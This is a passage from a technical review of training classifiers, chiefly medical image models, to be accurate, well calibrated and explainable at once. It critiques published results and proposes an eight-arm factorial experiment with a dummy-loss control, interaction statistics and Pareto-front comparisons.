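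On Movies, the three losses separately raised accuracy by 1.7, 2.6 and 2.5 points, a total of 6.8, but together they raised it by only 2.5. The losses may all have corrected the same weakness. On FEVER, a stricter score counts a prediction only if the label is right and the explanation is complete. The faithfulness loss alone lowered this score from 80.1% to 75.4%, but with all three losses it was 80.9%, so at least one of the other two must have offset the harm. The team did not train a network with just two of the losses, so their results cannot show which one.

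The team also measured each property only in the basic network and in the one trained for that property. The results therefore don't show whether confidence indication training made explanations more faithful, or whether faithfulness training made them better at revealing confidence. Faithfulness training raised the share of labels that the selected sentences alone preserved from 85.1% to 97.4% on FEVER, but by less than two points on the other datasets. On Movies, the network still gave the same label to 91.3% of reviews after the team removed the selected sentences, compared with 92.2% before faithfulness training. The selected sentences were therefore usually enough for the label but seldom necessary. Confidence indication training cut the average gap between the confidence in the label and the top sentence score on FEVER from 0.10 to 0.05.

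To test for a change in behaviour, Atanasova and colleagues gave the trained networks the claim or question without the document, so that a correct label could come only from guesswork or a shortcut. With all three losses, accuracy on these inputs fell from 75.7% to 73.8% on FEVER and from 63.5% to 61.0% on MultiRC. They take this as a sign that the networks relied more on the document. The drops are small, though, and a network can also do worse on incomplete inputs because they are unfamiliar.

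The added losses could not replace the human marks. Without those marks, agreement on FEVER was 56.1 with no added losses and 57.3 with all three, compared with 93.9 for the basic version.

### A medical transformer with uncertainty and prototypes

Sibhai's (2026) master's thesis at Lakehead University, *Uncertainty-guided Transformer learning for trustworthy medical image classification*, combines accuracy, uncertainty and explanation in one image classifier. Sibhai reports that calibration improved reliably on four kinds of medical image, while gains in accuracy varied. Sibhai and colleagues give detailed figures for this kind of model in their paper on MedFormer-UR.

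Their network uses its uncertainty as well as reporting it. In the later stages, a second set of layers proposes a correction to the output of attention. The network shrinks this correction for uncertain patches, and then multiplies the whole correction by

1 − β · (average uncertainty of the image)

With an average uncertainty of 0.5 and β = 0.8, 60% of the correction remains.

The training loss contains the cross-entropy on the label and two terms for the prototypes. One rewards a close match between each prototype and some patch, and the other penalises similarity between prototypes of the same class. If the dataset includes outlines of the tissue, another term trains the network to make corrections in the outlined tissue. No term compares the uncertainty with the network's errors, so the model has no uncertainty loss by the definition used here. The part that computes uncertainty learns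 only through its effect on the predicted label.

The prototype loss also has a weakness as an explanation loss. As written, its formula rewards every prototype for matching a patch in every image, so it rewards a "malignant" prototype for resembling part of a benign scan.

| Images | Accuracy: ordinary MedFormer | Accuracy: extended model with β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 80.0% | 89.3% |
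| Breast tissue under a microscope | 92.1% | 93.0% |
| Brain MRI | 97.3% | 98.1% |
| Mammograms | 62.9% | 67.3% |

Accuracy rose on all four datasets, but with β = 0 an image's average uncertainty had no effect on the correction. The prototypes or the extra layers may account for most of the gain.

The team studied calibration in detail only on mammograms, where they tried 15 values of β. The ECE was 0.184 for the ordinary network, 0.117 with β = 0 and 0.069 with β = 0.8, the best value. It rose to 0.156 at 0.85 and 0.228 at 0.9, and four of the 15 values gave worse calibration than the ordinary network. Such jumps between neighbouring values look more like noise than an effect of β, and Sibhai and colleagues report no repeated training runs. They also chose the best value using test results and did not apply temperature scaling to the ordinary network. The improvement at β = 0 is therefore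 weak evidence for the design, and the further improvement at β = 0.8 is even weaker evidence.

The team does not score explanation quality. It shows pictures of the prototypes that best match a scan, taken from a version without uncertainty routing, and maps of uncertainty from a version with β = 0.7. Evaluating all three goals would require scoring a single version on each.

### Eight networks to compare

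Developers often test a system by removing one component at a time. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026), a study of coding agents that set up simulations, notes that this method cannot separate each component's effect from the effect of combining them. A factorial experiment can, because it tests the components in combination.

*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) used this approach on small language models, testing five published improvements in 16 combinations and training each combination twice. One improvement, a gate on the output of attention, lowered the loss by 0.019 when it was the only change, but on average across the combinations it made no clear difference. Testing the gate alone would have misled anyone planning to use it with the other improvements.

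Every network needs the task loss, because it would not learn to classify without it. The uncertainty and explanation losses can each be turned on or off, which gives four combinations. A third loss that can be turned on or off, a dummy loss, is useful as a control, because any added loss may act as a regulariser and raise accuracy a little, even if it has nothing to do with explanation. The dummy loss has the same form as the explanation loss and takes the same compute, but lacks its information.

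In the ultrasound example, the three switches could be:

- an uncertainty loss, such as the Brier score on the predicted label;
- an explanation loss that penalises input gradients outside the lesion;
- a dummy loss that penalises input gradients outside a region of the same shape in a random place.

Turning each of the three added losses on or off gives eight versions, or arms, of the experiment: one with none, three with one, three with two, and one with all three. The dummy loss needs a multiplier that makes its gradient about as long as that of the explanation loss. If the dummy loss raises accuracy as much as the explanation loss does, the gain did not come from knowing where the lesion is. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest a similar test, in which researchers deliberately train networks towards uninformative explanations.

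*CONCORD-Rec* (2026), on a recommendation system, has the same structure, with three components, eight combinations and an equal training budget for each.

With only eight arms, it is better to train them all. Training only four, with each loss alone and all three together, would halve the number of runs. But in those four arms, the dummy is on exactly when the uncertainty and explanation losses are both on or both off, so the effect of combining those two losses could not be separated from the effect of the dummy. Training more seeds would not remove this ambiguity. Sengupta accepted the same kind of ambiguity to avoid running 16 of 32 combinations, so the effect of each pair of components is mixed with an effect of the other three.

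### Measuring an interaction

Suppose the four arms without the dummy have these accuracies:

| | No explanation loss | Explanation loss |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty loss | 80.0% | 79.8% |
| Uncertainty loss | 80.5% | 81.0% |

Without the uncertainty loss, the explanation loss lowers accuracy by 0.2 points. With it, the explanation loss raises accuracy by 0.5 points. The difference between these two effects is the interaction:

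81.0 − 80.5 − 79.8 + 80.0 = +0.7

Someone who tested the explanation loss alone would have rejected it, although the best network uses it.

Whether 0.7 points is more than chance depends on how much accuracy varies between training runs. If the standard deviation is 0.4 points and each arm has five seeds, each arm's average has a standard error of 0.4/√5, or 0.18. The interaction combines four such averages, so its standard error is √4 × 0.18, or about 0.36. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 1.5 points and includes zero, so the result is only suggestive. About 11 seeds per arm would give an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of this size.

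The arms with the dummy give a second estimate of the same interaction. If it is also 0.7, the average of the two has a standard error of about 0.25, and the interval narrows to between 0.2 and 1.2. If the two estimates differ a lot, the dummy changes how the losses interact.

Researchers should estimate the standard deviation from repeated runs. Sengupta estimated the standard deviation of the loss at 0.020 by applying a common statistical shortcut to a single run of each combination, but repeated runs gave 0.0036. The shortcut assumes that most effects are close to zero, so it counted many small real effects as noise. Runs with the same seed should also use the same order of training scans in every arm, as in Sengupta's experiment. Researchers can then compute the interaction separately for each seed and check whether its sign stays the same.

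More seeds cannot make up for a small test set. The breast ultrasound collection that Sibhai and colleagues used would suit this experiment because it includes lesion outlines, which they did not use. But it has only 780 images, so if a fifth of them form the test set, a difference of 0.7 points is about one image.

A positive interaction doesn't by itself show reinforcement, because it can also occur when the two losses together reduce accuracy. If the four accuracies were 80.0%, 79.0%, 79.0% and 78.7%, the interaction would again be +0.7, because the combined harm is smaller than the sum of the separate harms, but the network with both losses would be the least accurate of the four. With accuracies of 80%, 81%, 81% and 81.5%, the interaction is −0.5, even though the network with both losses is the most accurate.

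The interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. If each loss alone raises accuracy from 90% to 95% and both together reach 97.5%, the interaction is −2.5 percentage points. On a log scale of error rate, the interaction is zero, because each loss halves the error rate whether or not the other is present.

Showing reinforcement therefore requires comparing the network with both losses directly against the other arms. It has to be at least as accurate as the best of them, at least as well calibrated as the network with only the uncertainty loss, and at least as well explained as the network with only the explanation loss. It also has to be better on at least one of the three goals. In the first example, it is 0.5 points more accurate than the network with only the uncertainty loss, with a standard error of about 0.25, so this comparison is also only suggestive. "At least as good"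 needs a margin too, because no experiment can prove that two accuracies are exactly equal. The researchers might decide beforehand to accept a drop in accuracy of up to 0.3 points, then require the confidence interval to exclude any larger drop.

### Fair tuning and a fair baseline

Every arm needs the same number of tuning runs, because a combination of losses can fail simply because it was tuned too little, as may have happened when Dembinsky and colleagues combined four losses. With 20 tuning runs and five final seeds for each arm, the experiment takes 200 training runs. The arm with all three added losses has three multipliers to tune. The plain classifier has none, so its tuning runs can go toward the learning rate and ordinary protection against overfitting.

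All arms should also use the same amount of compute. A penalty on input gradients roughly doubles the compute needed for each training step, so arms without the penalty should train for longer or use a larger network.

The most important baseline is a plain classifier calibrated and explained after training. It needs no additional arm, only temperature scaling and a standard explanation method applied to the network trained without added losses. Recent results suggest that this baseline is hard to beat on calibration. For language models used as classifiers, *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos* (2026) plots ECE against compute on five test sets. On four of them, no method both used less compute and was better calibrated than temperature scaling.

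*Calibration in One Go* (2026) trains a vision transformer and its calibration step together on CIFAR-10. The best joint version reduced the negative log-likelihood from 0.81 to 0.76, the same improvement as temperature scaling gave the ordinary network. The joint version's main advantage was its higher accuracy, 75.0% compared with 73.5%, which a comparison of calibration alone would have missed.

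Researchers should therefore score all eight arms before and after temperature scaling, to see whether any gain from the uncertainty loss remains.

### Scores, new hospitals and whole fronts

Every arm of the experiment needs separate scores for accuracy, uncertainty and explanation. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) found that removing attention layers from language models could damage both calibration and the faithfulness of explanations without changing accuracy, so measuring accuracy alone could miss such damage.

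The scores should also differ from the training losses. If the explanation loss penalises input gradients, researchers could score the explanations by hiding the lesion or the background and checking how the prediction changes. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reports that importance scores can vary drastically with what fills the hidden region, so researchers should first recalibrate every network on partly hidden scans and use several fillings. They could also retrain a network without the highest-ranked regions, as Decker and colleagues did with tabular data.

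The test data should include scans from other hospitals and scans where a planted marker no longer predicts the diagnosis. The researchers should not use these scans to choose the multipliers, and they should report the interaction separately for familiar and unfamiliar scans. A positive interaction on unfamiliar scans and a negative one on familiar scans would suggest that the losses remove a shortcut. A positive interaction on both would suggest a more general benefit.

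Comparing one network per arm shows only one balance between the goals for each arm, and other multipliers might give a different one. An alternative is to compare whole Pareto fronts by hypervolume, the volume that each front dominates. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) defines it for two goals as the area that the front covers relative to a reference point. A front that dominates another always has a larger area.

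*COM-BOM* (2025), which searches for good examples to put in a language model's prompt, uses an accuracy of 0% and an ECE of 1 as the reference point. Measured from that point, the rectangle for a network with an accuracy of 80% and an ECE of 0.05 has an area of 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.760. For a network with an accuracy of 78% and an ECE of 0.02, the area is 0.78 × 0.98 = 0.764. Together the two rectangles cover 0.783, because each includes a strip that the other lacks. Adding an explanation score as a third axis turns the area into a volume.

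The choice of reference point can change which network ranks higher. If it moves to an accuracy of 75% and an ECE of 0.15, the first network covers an area of 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0050 and the second 0.03 × 0.13 = 0.0039, which reverses their order. The researchers should fix the reference point before they see any results, for example at the worst values a clinic would accept.

*Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) uses volumes to compare combinations of components in networks meant to be both accurate and small. The best combination for each task scores 1. One component averaged only 0.124 alone and would have looked almost worthless if tested only that way, but combining it with another component raised the average from that component's 0.718 alone to 0.981.

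Arms with more runs tend to have larger volumes, since an extra network can enlarge a front but never shrink it. Arms with more losses also have an advantage, because with unlimited tuning an arm with both losses could set either multiplier close to zero and reproduce almost any network from the other arms. To show reinforcement, its volume should therefore exceed that of a front drawn from the two single-loss arms together, with the same total number of runs. Selecting the front on validation scans and computing its volume on test scans prevents lucky runs from inflating the volume.

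### Results that would count against reinforcement

Several results would weaken the case for training on all three goals at once:

- Temperature scaling and an explanation method applied to the plain classifier give equally good results on all three goals.
- The dummy loss raises accuracy as much as the explanation loss, alone or together with the uncertainty loss.
- Heatmaps fall on the lesion more often, but hiding the lesion or the background changes the predictions no more or less than before.
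- The explanation loss makes the network less certain about partly hidden scans than the visible evidence justifies, so deletion scores rise while calibration on those scans gets worse.
- Accuracy or calibration improves on scans from the training hospital and deteriorates elsewhere.
- The front of the arm with both losses lies within the combined front of the single-loss arms.
- The interaction changes sign between seeds, or disappears when the plain classifier gets the same amount of tuning.

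None of these results would prove that the goals conflict, because a different explanation loss or a longer search might still produce reinforcement.
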